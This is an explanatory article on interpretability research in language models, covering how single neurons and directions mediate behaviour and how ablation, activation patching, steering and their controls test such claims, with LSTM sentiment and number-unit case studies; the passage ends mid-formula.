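# Single neurons and directions that mediate behaviour in language models

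## Neurons, directions and subspaces inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. To do this, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, afresh for each input. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how they produce the model's behaviour. They have repeatedly found that a very small part of this computation can matter a great deal. In some models, one number reflects whether a text is favourable or hostile. In others, removing one pattern across thousands of numbers changes how the model responds to a whole class of requests.

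These findings involve two kinds of object, neurons and directions. A neuron is one hidden unit in a particular part of the network, and its activation is a single number. A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions across a list of activations, and a single number also measures how strongly that pattern is present. For several years, most of the field regarded neurons as too tangled to study one at a time. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire argued the opposite in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), and others soon disputed how far their numerical results generalise.

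### One token's path through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in units called tokens. For simplicity, we can treat each word in the unfinished sentence "The secretary near the cars" as one token. The model looks up the last token, "cars", in a table called the embedding to get a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. In a small version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, this vector has 768 entries.

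The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture of it that most later work uses. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"). Each block takes the stream as its input, computes something, and adds the result back. No block overwrites the stream, so after any layer

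new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. A verb after "The secretary near the cars" must be singular, such as "has", to agree with "secretary", but the vector at "cars" starts out with no information about "secretary". An attention head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, multiplies the vector at each position by a learned matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at "cars". Each layer runs many such heads in parallel. The MLP block then works on each position separately, and it contains the neurons.

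After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The unembedding holds one vector per token (50,257 of them in GPT-2). A token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the stream, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The model then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all to get probabilities. If the logit of "has" exceeds that of "have" by 1, the model gives "has" about 2.7 times the probability of "have".

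Because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, a researcher can split the difference between the logits for "has" and "have" into a contribution from every head and every neuron. However, the model rescales the residual stream before each block and before the unembedding by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so the contributions add up exactly only if that factor is held fixed. A vector that an early layer adds can also affect what later layers compute, and the direct sum does not capture these indirect effects.

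### Directions, projection and subspaces

A direction is a vector of length 1 in the space of activations. Its length carries no information, so it specifies only the proportions between the entries. The component of an activation vector along a direction is their dot product. With a stream of only three numbers, let x = (2, 1, 0) and d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The length of d is 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the component of x along d is

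2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2.0.

The projection of x on d is the part of x that lies along d, here 2.0 × d = (1.2, 1.6, 0). The remainder of x, (0.8, −0.6, 0), is perpendicular to d because their dot product is zero. Adding 3 × d to x raises the component along d from 2.0 to 5.0, and subtracting the projection from x sets that component to zero. Neither operation changes the remainder. Most experiments on directions use versions of these two operations on vectors with thousands of entries.

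Researchers also compare vectors by cosine similarity, which is their dot product after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be built by scaling and adding a given set of directions. Its dimension is the smallest number of directions needed to build it. For example, the multiples of a single direction d form a line, which has one dimension, and the vectors in three-dimensional space whose third entry is zero form a plane, which has two. Subspaces matter because the residual stream is large and each component uses only a small part of it. Elhage and colleagues report that the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while an attention head often works with only 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore add vectors in separate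 subspaces without interfering, and what a head adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

### What a neuron computes

A neuron in the original transformer takes the dot product of the stream with a learned input vector and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of this function is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a second learned vector, the output vector, which is the same for every input, and adds the product to the stream.

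Most recent models use a more complex unit. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tried several versions of the MLP block that multiply two input values together, and found that they predicted missing text slightly better than ReLU at the same parameter count and computation. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), one of these versions, SwiGLU, is now standard in open models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

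A SwiGLU neuron has three learned vectors: a gate vector, an "up" vector and an output vector. Its computation runs as follows.

1. The dot product of the (rescaled) stream with the gate vector gives the gate value.
2. The function Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) transforms the gate value. It leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings large negative numbers close to zero. For mildly negative numbers it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28 at the lowest.
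3. The dot product of the stream with the up vector gives the up value.
4. The product of the two results is the neuron's activation, which multiplies the output vector, and the neuron adds that to the stream.

In the three-number example, still ignoring the rescaling, a neuron might have gate vector (1, 0, 0), up vector (0, 1, 0) and output vector d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). For x = (2, 1, 0), the gate value is 2, which Swish turns into 1.76, and the up value is 1. The activation is their product, 1.76, so the neuron adds (1.06, 1.41, 0) to the stream, and the stream's component along d rises from 2.0 to 3.76. If x were (2, −1, 0), the activation would be −1.76 and the neuron would subtract the same vector. If x were (−5, 1, 0), Swish would turn the gate value of −5 into about −0.03, and the neuron would add almost nothing.

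So every neuron has its own direction, which it adds to the stream or subtracts from it in amounts that depend on the context. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call this a "context-gated steering vector". The term comes from steering, a technique in which a researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way. With a neuron, the model's own weights determine when the vector is added.

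The effect of a neuron's direction on the output can be partly read from the weights alone. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) shows that the dot product of a neuron's output vector with a token's unembedding vector is a fixed score for that token. Before the probabilities are normalised to sum to 1, the neuron scales the token's probability by e raised to the product of this score and the neuron's activation. For one output vector in GPT-2, the highest-scoring tokens are "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and similar words. Graduate students examined the 30 top-scoring tokens for each of 120 GPT-2 output vectors and could fit 37% of the tokens into some recognisable pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors.

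The gate makes neurons harder to study than they were in the older design. The gate value and the up value can each be positive or negative, which gives four combinations. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) show that one neuron can behave quite differently in each. Their example is a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model, whose output vector nearly matches the unembedding vector of "again". On a sample of about 20 million tokens, 67.7% of its activations combined a positive gate value with a negative up value, so the neuron subtracted its output vector. The clearest link to "again" appeared in the 17.3% of cases where both values were negative. The activation is then positive, and the strongest instances occurred where "again" was a likely next word, for instance after "once". A researcher who collected only the texts with the largest activations overall would have missed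 this link.

A neuron can also promote a word mainly by subtracting its output vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), also by Shone and Dunlap, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" both when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In both cases the neuron's activation is negative, and the reverse of its output vector points towards "John".

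A neuron's input and output vectors may also point in similar or opposite directions. If the up vector and the output vector both point along the direction for the word "review", the neuron can amplify a "review" signal already in the stream; if they point in opposite directions, it can cancel the signal. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the two vectors across 12 models in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. The typical cosine similarity was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the late ones. So a neuron that responds to a concept may be strengthening or removing it, and the texts that activate the neuron do not show which.

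### Why neurons are natural units and the stream's coordinates are not

Each entry of the residual stream is also a single number, but in theory there is no reason to expect an individual entry, such as the 300th, to represent anything in particular. Suppose an engineer applied one fixed rotation to every vector in the stream and adjusted every matrix that takes input from the stream or adds output to it to compensate. The model would compute exactly the same function, but the 300th entry would now be a mixture of all the old ones. Elhage and colleagues (2021) therefore describe the stream as having no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture favours its coordinate axes over any other set of perpendicular directions.

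MLP activations are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. For example, two ReLU neurons with inputs (1, −1) output (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), applying ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. Because the result depends on the axes, the neurons form a privileged basis. This gives concepts some reason to line up with individual neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will. Elhage and colleagues reported limited success in finding neurons they could interpret. A leading explanation is superposition, the proposal that models store more concepts than they have dimensions.

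The choice of basis affects how many units are needed to preserve a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that preserves Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the correct verb form when every other unit is held at its average value. They counted units both in the MLP activations and in the MLP output, after the output vectors have been scaled and summed. The same information passes through both, but the sets of activations were about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because only the activations have a privileged basis.

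In trained models, some coordinates of the residual stream take extreme values, up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and found 20 to 60 such coordinates, out of 1,280, in a typical layer. They then rotated a trained variant of the model whose rescaling step does not depend on the axes, and its accuracy barely changed. Models they trained with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers learned just as well, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream.

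The most likely cause is Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting weights during training. It scales the update to each weight by that weight's own gradient history, and so treats the axes as special. Elhage and colleagues did not reach a firm conclusion, but later work also suggests that Adam is the cause. *S2D* (2026) cites comparisons in which models trained with Adam developed outlier coordinates to a far greater degree than models trained with plain gradient descent. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) predicts that RMSProp and Lion share this property with Adam, but that Muon and Shampoo do not. The special coordinates seem to be a by-product of training that the model does not need.

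The basis also determines what "few" can mean. A model has a fixed set of neurons (458,752 in Llama-3.1-8B), so one can count how many a behaviour needs and call the behaviour sparse if the number is small. In the residual stream, a count of coordinates depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, but the dimension of a subspace does not, so a representation is called low-dimensional if a subspace with few dimensions contains it. The two measures can differ. A hundred neurons with parallel output vectors write to only one dimension of the residual stream, while a single direction in the space of MLP activations may have a non-zero entry for every neuron in the layer.

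### Four claims in one

The statement that a neuron or a direction "controls" a concept usually combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Researchers can read the concept from the unit. This is a correlation, and a unit can track a concept without affecting the output. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes the case for features, units that a second network learns from the activations: two can be active on the same prompt while only one of them influences the answer.

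2. Few units are involved. Many units may share the work even when each of them is easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

3. Changing the units changes the behaviour. Only an intervention can establish this, and the best unit for detecting a concept need not be the best one for producing it. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods did.

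4. The same holds elsewhere. An experiment covers particular prompts and a particular model, and another model may divide the work differently. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. Within Google's Gemma 3 family the number went from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, even as the share of all neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

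## What it means for a neuron or direction to mediate a behaviour, and how that is tested

A neuron mediates a behaviour if something in the input affects the output and at least part of that effect passes through the neuron. This is a more specific claim than saying that changing the neuron changes the output. Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for separating such pathways. Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their recovery. The drug then has a direct effect on recovery and an indirect effect through the aspirin. A trial that only compares patients who did and did not take the drug measures the two effects together.

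### Total, direct and indirect effects

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied this method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). Parts of GPT-2 took the place of the aspirin, and the behaviour was gender stereotyping. For the prompt "The nurse said that", they divided the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1.

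Let z be the value of the component under study, and let y(prompt, z) be the ratio when the model runs on that prompt with the component at that value. The three effects are

total effect = y(man, z from man) / y(nurse, z from nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, z from nurse) / y(nurse, z from nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, z from man) / y(nurse, z from nurse) − 1.

In the example, the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect, a researcher runs the model on the "nurse" prompt but overwrites the component with the value it had on the "man" prompt. If this doubles the ratio, the indirect effect is 1. To measure the direct effect, the researcher runs the model on the "man" prompt but gives the component its value from the "nurse" prompt. A researcher can run the same sentence through a model any number of times, with and without the change, whereas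 a drug trial can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

If the whole effect passes through one component, that component's indirect effect equals the total effect and the direct effect is zero. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total in a linear model, but they may not in a transformer. Many researchers measure effects as differences rather than ratios. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines the indirect effect as the difference in any chosen output measure between a normal run and a run with the component set to another value.

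Vig and colleagues averaged the effects over 2,873 prompts built from 17 templates and 169 professions. The average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112.3, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights. Changing about 4% of what they call neurons, at the position of the profession word, had as much effect as changing all of them. In a separate experiment on pronouns, 10 of the model's 144 attention heads matched the effect of all the heads.

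The "neurons" in the 4% figure are coordinates of each layer's output vector, not hidden units of an MLP. Of these, 57% came from the embedding and the first layer, where the vector still largely reflects the word itself. Changing them is close to replacing "nurse" with "man" in the prompt, so the 4% figure is weaker evidence for a compact gender mechanism than it appears. The effect was also less concentrated when Vig and colleagues replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they". In the medium GPT-2, it was spread much more evenly across the layers.

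Each coordinate had very little effect alone. Their separate indirect effects added up to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. Part of this gap may come from measuring effects as ratios. If ten components each multiply the he/she ratio by 1.6, each has an indirect effect of 0.6, and the ten effects add up to 6. Together they multiply the ratio by about 110, an effect of 109. On a logarithmic scale, the ten contributions would add. Whatever the cause, a search that tests components one at a time can badly underestimate what a group of them does.

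### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it eliminates the behaviour, and sufficient if inserting its value produces the behaviour where it would not otherwise occur. It is specific if changing it alters little else.

Necessity alone is weak evidence that a component mediates a behaviour. Cutting a machine's power cable stops whatever task the machine is doing, but the cable carries nothing about that task. Language models have parts like this. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models on six tasks, including addition, multiple-choice science questions and indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For each task, they selected the attention heads and whole MLP blocks with the highest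 estimated importance and set their outputs to zero.

On five of the six tasks, removing a task's own set of components did clearly more damage than removing a random set of the same size. To test specificity, Li and Subramani compared the drop in accuracy on a task after removing its own set with the average drop after removing the other five tasks' sets. The difference was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they estimated importance. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six sets, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani selected individual neurons instead, the difference rose to 29.4 or 26.8 points. Neurons can therefore be much more specific than larger components. However, removing the neurons selected for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged, so the method did not work for every task.

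A component can also be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, or the reverse. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an imaginary example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". In the example, a researcher also runs the model on two random words.

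- Copying activations from the random prompt into the "Nobel Peace" run, which is called noising, breaks the prediction at the head, at the neuron or at the embeddings. All of them are necessary.
- Copying activations the other way, which is called denoising, restores "Prize" only at the neuron. The head's output is no use without "Peace", so the head is not sufficient.

If two components could each produce the answer independently, restoring either one would be enough to recover it, and removing only one would change nothing. Real models sometimes behave like this, because other components compensate for the one a researcher removes.

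The neuron in the example is sufficient only because it comes last and its activation already reflects the head's output. In the extreme case, copying the entire residual stream after the final layer would reproduce any answer. Sufficiency is therefore informative only when the component is a small part of what the model has computed by that point.

### Ablation, patching and steering

The common interventions all replace one value with another, but they differ in where the new value comes from. The table shows each intervention for a neuron with activation a and for a direction d in the residual stream. The last column continues the example of x = (2, 1, 0) and d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), where the component of x along d is 2.0.

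| Intervention | Neuron | Direction | Result for x = (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | a becomes 0 | x − (x·d)d | (0.8, −0.6, 0) |
| Mean ablation | a becomes its average | x + (average component − x·d)d | (1.4, 0.2, 0) if the average component is 1 |
| Resampling or patching | a becomes its value on another prompt | x + (x′·d − x·d)d | (0.2, −1.4, 0) if the other prompt's component is −1 |
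| Steering | a becomes a + c | x + cd | (3.8, 3.4, 0) if c is 3 |

Resampling uses a random prompt as the other prompt, while activation patching uses one the researcher chooses. The operation in the first row, x − (x·d)d, completely removes the direction d at one point in the model, but later layers can add it back. Removing a direction once is therefore a weaker intervention than removing it after every layer.

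*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways ablation can do damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing happens when the replacement value passes misleading information to later layers, either because it fits a different input or because it conflicts with the rest of the residual stream. Zero is not a neutral value for most components, so zero ablation can cause both.

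To separate the effect of lost information from that of spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant value that does the least damage. This constant, like zero or the mean, carries no information about the input, so any extra damage from another value must come from spoofing. They tested the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on IOI. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the measured importance therefore came from the inserted values.

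Setting a neuron to zero can give a misleading result, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a neuron's activation a is close to 2.5 on every question, and the answer margin (the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one) is 3 + 0.4a. The margin is normally 4. Setting the neuron to zero cuts it to 3, a loss of a quarter. Replacing the activation with its value on another question, say 2.4, leaves a margin of 3.96. The neuron adds a nearly fixed amount to the margin, and its activation carries almost no information about the question. Real models contain neurons that behave almost this way. In the terms of mediation analysis, changing the question has almost no indirect effect through the neuron, because the neuron's value hardly changes.

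Activation patching avoids this problem by comparing two normal runs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it in three steps.

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, with one component set to its saved value.

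If the third run shifts the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries some of the difference between the prompts. The usual score is

(patched margin − corrupted margin) / (clean margin − corrupted margin),

where the margin is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the clean result.

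The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre locates the components that handle the landmark. Translating the sentence into Italian locates those that handle the language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates those that select which fact to recall. The experiment doesn't detect components that act the same way on both prompts. This excludes the constant neuron, but it also hides components that contribute to the answer on both prompts, such as one that registers that the answer should be a place.

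Steering tests sufficiency, and its main weakness is that the researcher chooses the strength. A large enough vector will change almost any behaviour, if only by pushing the activations far outside their normal range. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) subtracted increasing multiples of a sentiment direction while a model continued an enthusiastic film review. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed fairly coherent. The researchers were still wary of steering, and trusted the result partly because patching the same direction had produced a similar effect.

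### Learning which subspace to swap

A researcher can in principle test every neuron, but there are infinitely many directions, so directions require a search. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a search method called distributed alignment search.

A network can store a variable along a direction that combines several units, as a tiny network with two hidden units shows. It computes whether two inputs are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and outputs "true" if its hidden values sum to more than 1.8. The hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94) for the inputs (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for (1, 1). Suppose we want to reproduce the effect of changing the first input from false to true by editing only the hidden layer. Copying the first unit's value from the second run into the first gives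 (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". This fails because the first input is stored along the direction (0.94, 0.34) rather than in the first unit alone. The component along that direction is 0 in the first run and 1 in the second. Copying that component gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the network correctly outputs "true".

In a real network nobody knows the right direction in advance, so the method learns it.

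1. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm for the task that includes an intermediate variable, such as "the first two objects are the same".
2. The network processes a base input and a source input.
3. A rotation turns both hidden vectors into new coordinates. The method copies a few of these coordinates from the source to the base and then reverses the rotation.
4. The network finishes its computation, and the researcher compares its output with the output of the algorithm when the variable takes the value from the source.
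5. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the two agree more often. The network's own weights stay fixed.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as activation patching in a transformed basis. The researcher has to choose the number of coordinates beforehand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which studies the language model Alpaca, uses a later version of the method that learns this number as well.

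Geiger and colleagues measured success by the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agreed. One network had to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs contained matching objects or neither did. The learned subspaces reached 100% agreement, compared with 60% for a brute-force search over groups of neurons.

Even with high agreement, a subspace may not represent what it seems to. In a version of the language model BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". Swapping the subspace's values between inputs always had the predicted effect on the output. But they could split the subspace almost perfectly into two parts that represented the identities of the two words, so the network had stored the words rather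 than the relation between them.

The search can also succeed for the wrong reason. Geiger and colleagues applied it to untrained random networks that solved the matching task no better than chance. It did not increase agreement when the hidden layers were small, but it did when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A large network contains enough accidental structure for a search to exploit. Even in trained models, a learned subspace can change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

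### Shortlisting neurons with gradients

Patching each neuron separately takes one run of the model per neuron for every pair of prompts, which for Llama-3.1-8B means more than 450,000 runs. Researchers therefore estimate the effects first. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the slope of the output measure with respect to every activation at once. Attribution patching multiplies this slope by the change in activation:

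estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × slope.

For the constant neuron above, the slope is 0.4 and the change is −0.1, so the estimate of −0.04 is exact. The estimate is inaccurate when the slope changes as the activation moves. If the output were a² and a moved from 1 to 3, the slope at the start would be 2 and the estimate 4, but the true change would be 8.

Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope at several points between the old and new values. In the example, the slope rises evenly from 2 to 6, so the average is 4 and the estimate is 8. This takes one backward pass per point. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, propose a method that needs only one in total. RelP modifies the backward pass to treat attention weights, the rescaling factor and the nonlinear part of each activation function as constants, and to halve the signal where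 the model multiplies two values, as in a gated neuron. In a test on 100 IOI prompts, the correlation with real patching for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the layers after the component, and little from the component itself. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the neuron's curvature alone made the estimates worse.

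*AtP* (2024) identifies two reasons gradient estimates can miss important components completely. When attention is saturated, the slope is close to zero even though a large change would matter, and positive and negative effects can cancel each other. Testing only the components that the gradient ranked high cannot reveal these misses. One remedy from the same paper is to patch random groups of the low-ranked components.

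Different estimates also produce different shortlists. Li and Subramani selected neurons for the same task with integrated gradients and with RelP, and only 16% of the neurons selected by either method were selected by both. If the two sets are the same size, just over a quarter of the neurons in each are also in the other.

A gradient predicts the effect of changing a neuron by extrapolating from a small change, so establishing that the output depends on the neuron requires an actual intervention. To study verb agreement, Arora and colleagues ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and then tested them in the unmodified model on 40 new pairs. Faithfulness is the share of the verb preference that remains when all but the selected neurons are set to their averages. Completeness is the share that remains when only the selected neurons are set to their averages. A good group scores close to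 1 on faithfulness, which shows that it is sufficient given average values elsewhere, and close to 0 on completeness, which shows that it is necessary.

### How the patching method changes the conclusion

Even real interventions can give conflicting results. Zhang and Nanda repeated several well-known experiments on models with up to 6 billion parameters, varying details that earlier researchers had often treated as minor.

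The results depended heavily on how the prompt was corrupted. Some researchers replace a key word with a similar one, while others add random noise to its embedding. In an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which suggested that the MLP blocks there retrieve the fact. With word replacement, the peak was two to five times lower and no longer stood out. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the two methods identified different attention heads.

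Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. They looked at a group of heads that copy the correct name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. Replacing a word preserved this pattern but swapped the roles of the two names, while noise divided the attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. This evidence is tentative, and they do not claim that every result based on noise is wrong.

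Some heads make the right answer less likely, and measuring the effect of patching by probability can also miss these heads. On the corrupted IOI prompts, the original name had an average probability of only 3%, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 3 percentage points on average. Probability missed one known harmful head for this reason, but the head's effect was clear in the difference between logits.

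Two other choices changed the findings. When Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring layers together, the peak effect was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the separate effects, and up to 75% higher in the original noise-based setting. In IOI, they missed most of the three name-copying heads when they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, but found all three with almost every method when they corrupted the two names at the start of the sentence.

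Some researchers recommend replacing words rather than adding noise, measuring logit differences rather than probabilities, and patching single layers before groups of layers. Even with these choices, corrupting different words traces different information through the model, so a claim that a component "stores the name" is incomplete without the inputs that the researchers contrasted.

### Controls

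A claim that a neuron or direction mediates a behaviour needs at least five comparisons.

- Random neurons from the same layers. Removing any large group of neurons does some harm. Li and Subramani therefore drew a random group with the same number and types of components, and counted only the damage beyond what that group caused.

- Random directions of equal size. In the sentiment study, Tigges and colleagues swapped the component along a learned direction between positive and negative prompts. This shifted the model's answer by 109.8% of the normal difference on simple template sentences and by 47.0% on real film reviews. For a random direction the figures were 0.4% and 0.1%. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to anything the model uses. A direction for some unrelated concept would be a harder comparison.

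- Values from other inputs. If zero ablation has a large effect and resampling has almost none, the model needs the neuron but the neuron does not distinguish between inputs.

- Held-out prompts. Any search over thousands of neurons, or over all possible directions, will find some that work by chance on the prompts it used. The learned sentiment direction reversed every answer on template sentences with new adjectives, but only 53.5% of answers on the real reviews. Even new prompts from the same template can therefore give too favourable a picture.

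- General capability. A model that can no longer produce coherent text will also stop showing the behaviour under study. Researchers therefore need to measure performance on unrelated tasks and ordinary text after the same intervention, at the same strength.

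## Single neurons that carry a concept or change an answer

The best-known early examples come from recurrent networks, the main kind of language model before transformers. A recurrent network processes text one step at a time. In its basic form, it has no attention to retrieve earlier words, so it must store whatever it retains in a fixed number of hidden units, whose values it updates at every step. The most common design was the LSTM ("long short-term memory"). Each LSTM unit has a memory value and learned gates that control when the unit stores new information, keeps what it has, or passes it on.

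### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units for about a month on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, solely to predict the next byte of text (usually one character). They then trained a simple classifier to label reviews positive or negative from the units' values at the end of each review. One unit stood out among those the classifier relied on. On IMDB film reviews, its values fell into two well-separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative reviews. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

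The unit also affected generated text. Radford and colleagues held it at 1 or −1 at every step while the network generated reviews. At 1 the network produced praise, such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced mostly complaints, although some of the negative reviews contained a favourable sentence. The evidence is a set of sample reviews rather than a measured success rate.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, disputed how much this one unit matters. They confirmed that it exists, both in the released network and in one they trained themselves. But accuracy barely changed when they trained a new classifier on only the other 4,095 units. It fell from 92.28% to 91.77% on IMDB and rose from 91.76% to 91.87% on short sentences from film reviews. The unit alone scored 88.52% on the short sentences, and most of 1,000 random groups of 100 units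 beat that score.

The two sets of results are compatible. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier but did not change the language model, so their result shows that a classifier can also detect sentiment from other units. The generation experiment shows that changing this one unit is enough to change the tone of the text.

It is not surprising that 100 ordinary units can match one very good one. Suppose a unit's values are normally distributed, and its averages for positive and negative reviews differ by only a quarter of its standard deviation. A threshold on that unit classifies about 55% of reviews correctly. A threshold on the sum of 100 such units with independent errors classifies about 89% correctly, close to the sentiment unit's score on the short sentences.

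Radford and colleagues were therefore wrong to infer that this unit holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment. The other units add only 0.58 percentage points, possibly because they largely duplicate it. Neither study removed the unit from the language model during generation, so neither shows whether the model needs it to keep the tone of a review consistent.

The concept is also narrower than overall sentiment. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of the short test sentences, the accuracy of a classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. The network's final state seems to reflect the tone of the latest words more than that of the whole text.

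### Units that carry grammatical number

Verb agreement provides a stronger case. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM with 1,300 units in two layers, which other researchers had trained on English Wikipedia. They set each unit to zero in turn and measured how often the model still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Two units had an unusually large effect. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and "small change" means a loss of less than 10%.

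| Sentence type | Full model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets / The boys greet | 100 | small change | small change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | small change | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | small change |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | small change |

Unit 776 matters only when the subject is plural, and unit 988 only when it is singular. Without the relevant unit, the model does no better than chance at verb agreement when a noun of the opposite number comes between subject and verb. The effect is specific, because the model still handles simple sentences. Unlike Donnelly and Roegiest's experiment, this one changed the language model itself.

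Lakretz and colleagues could also explain how the units work. An LSTM unit updates its memory by the rule

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate value,

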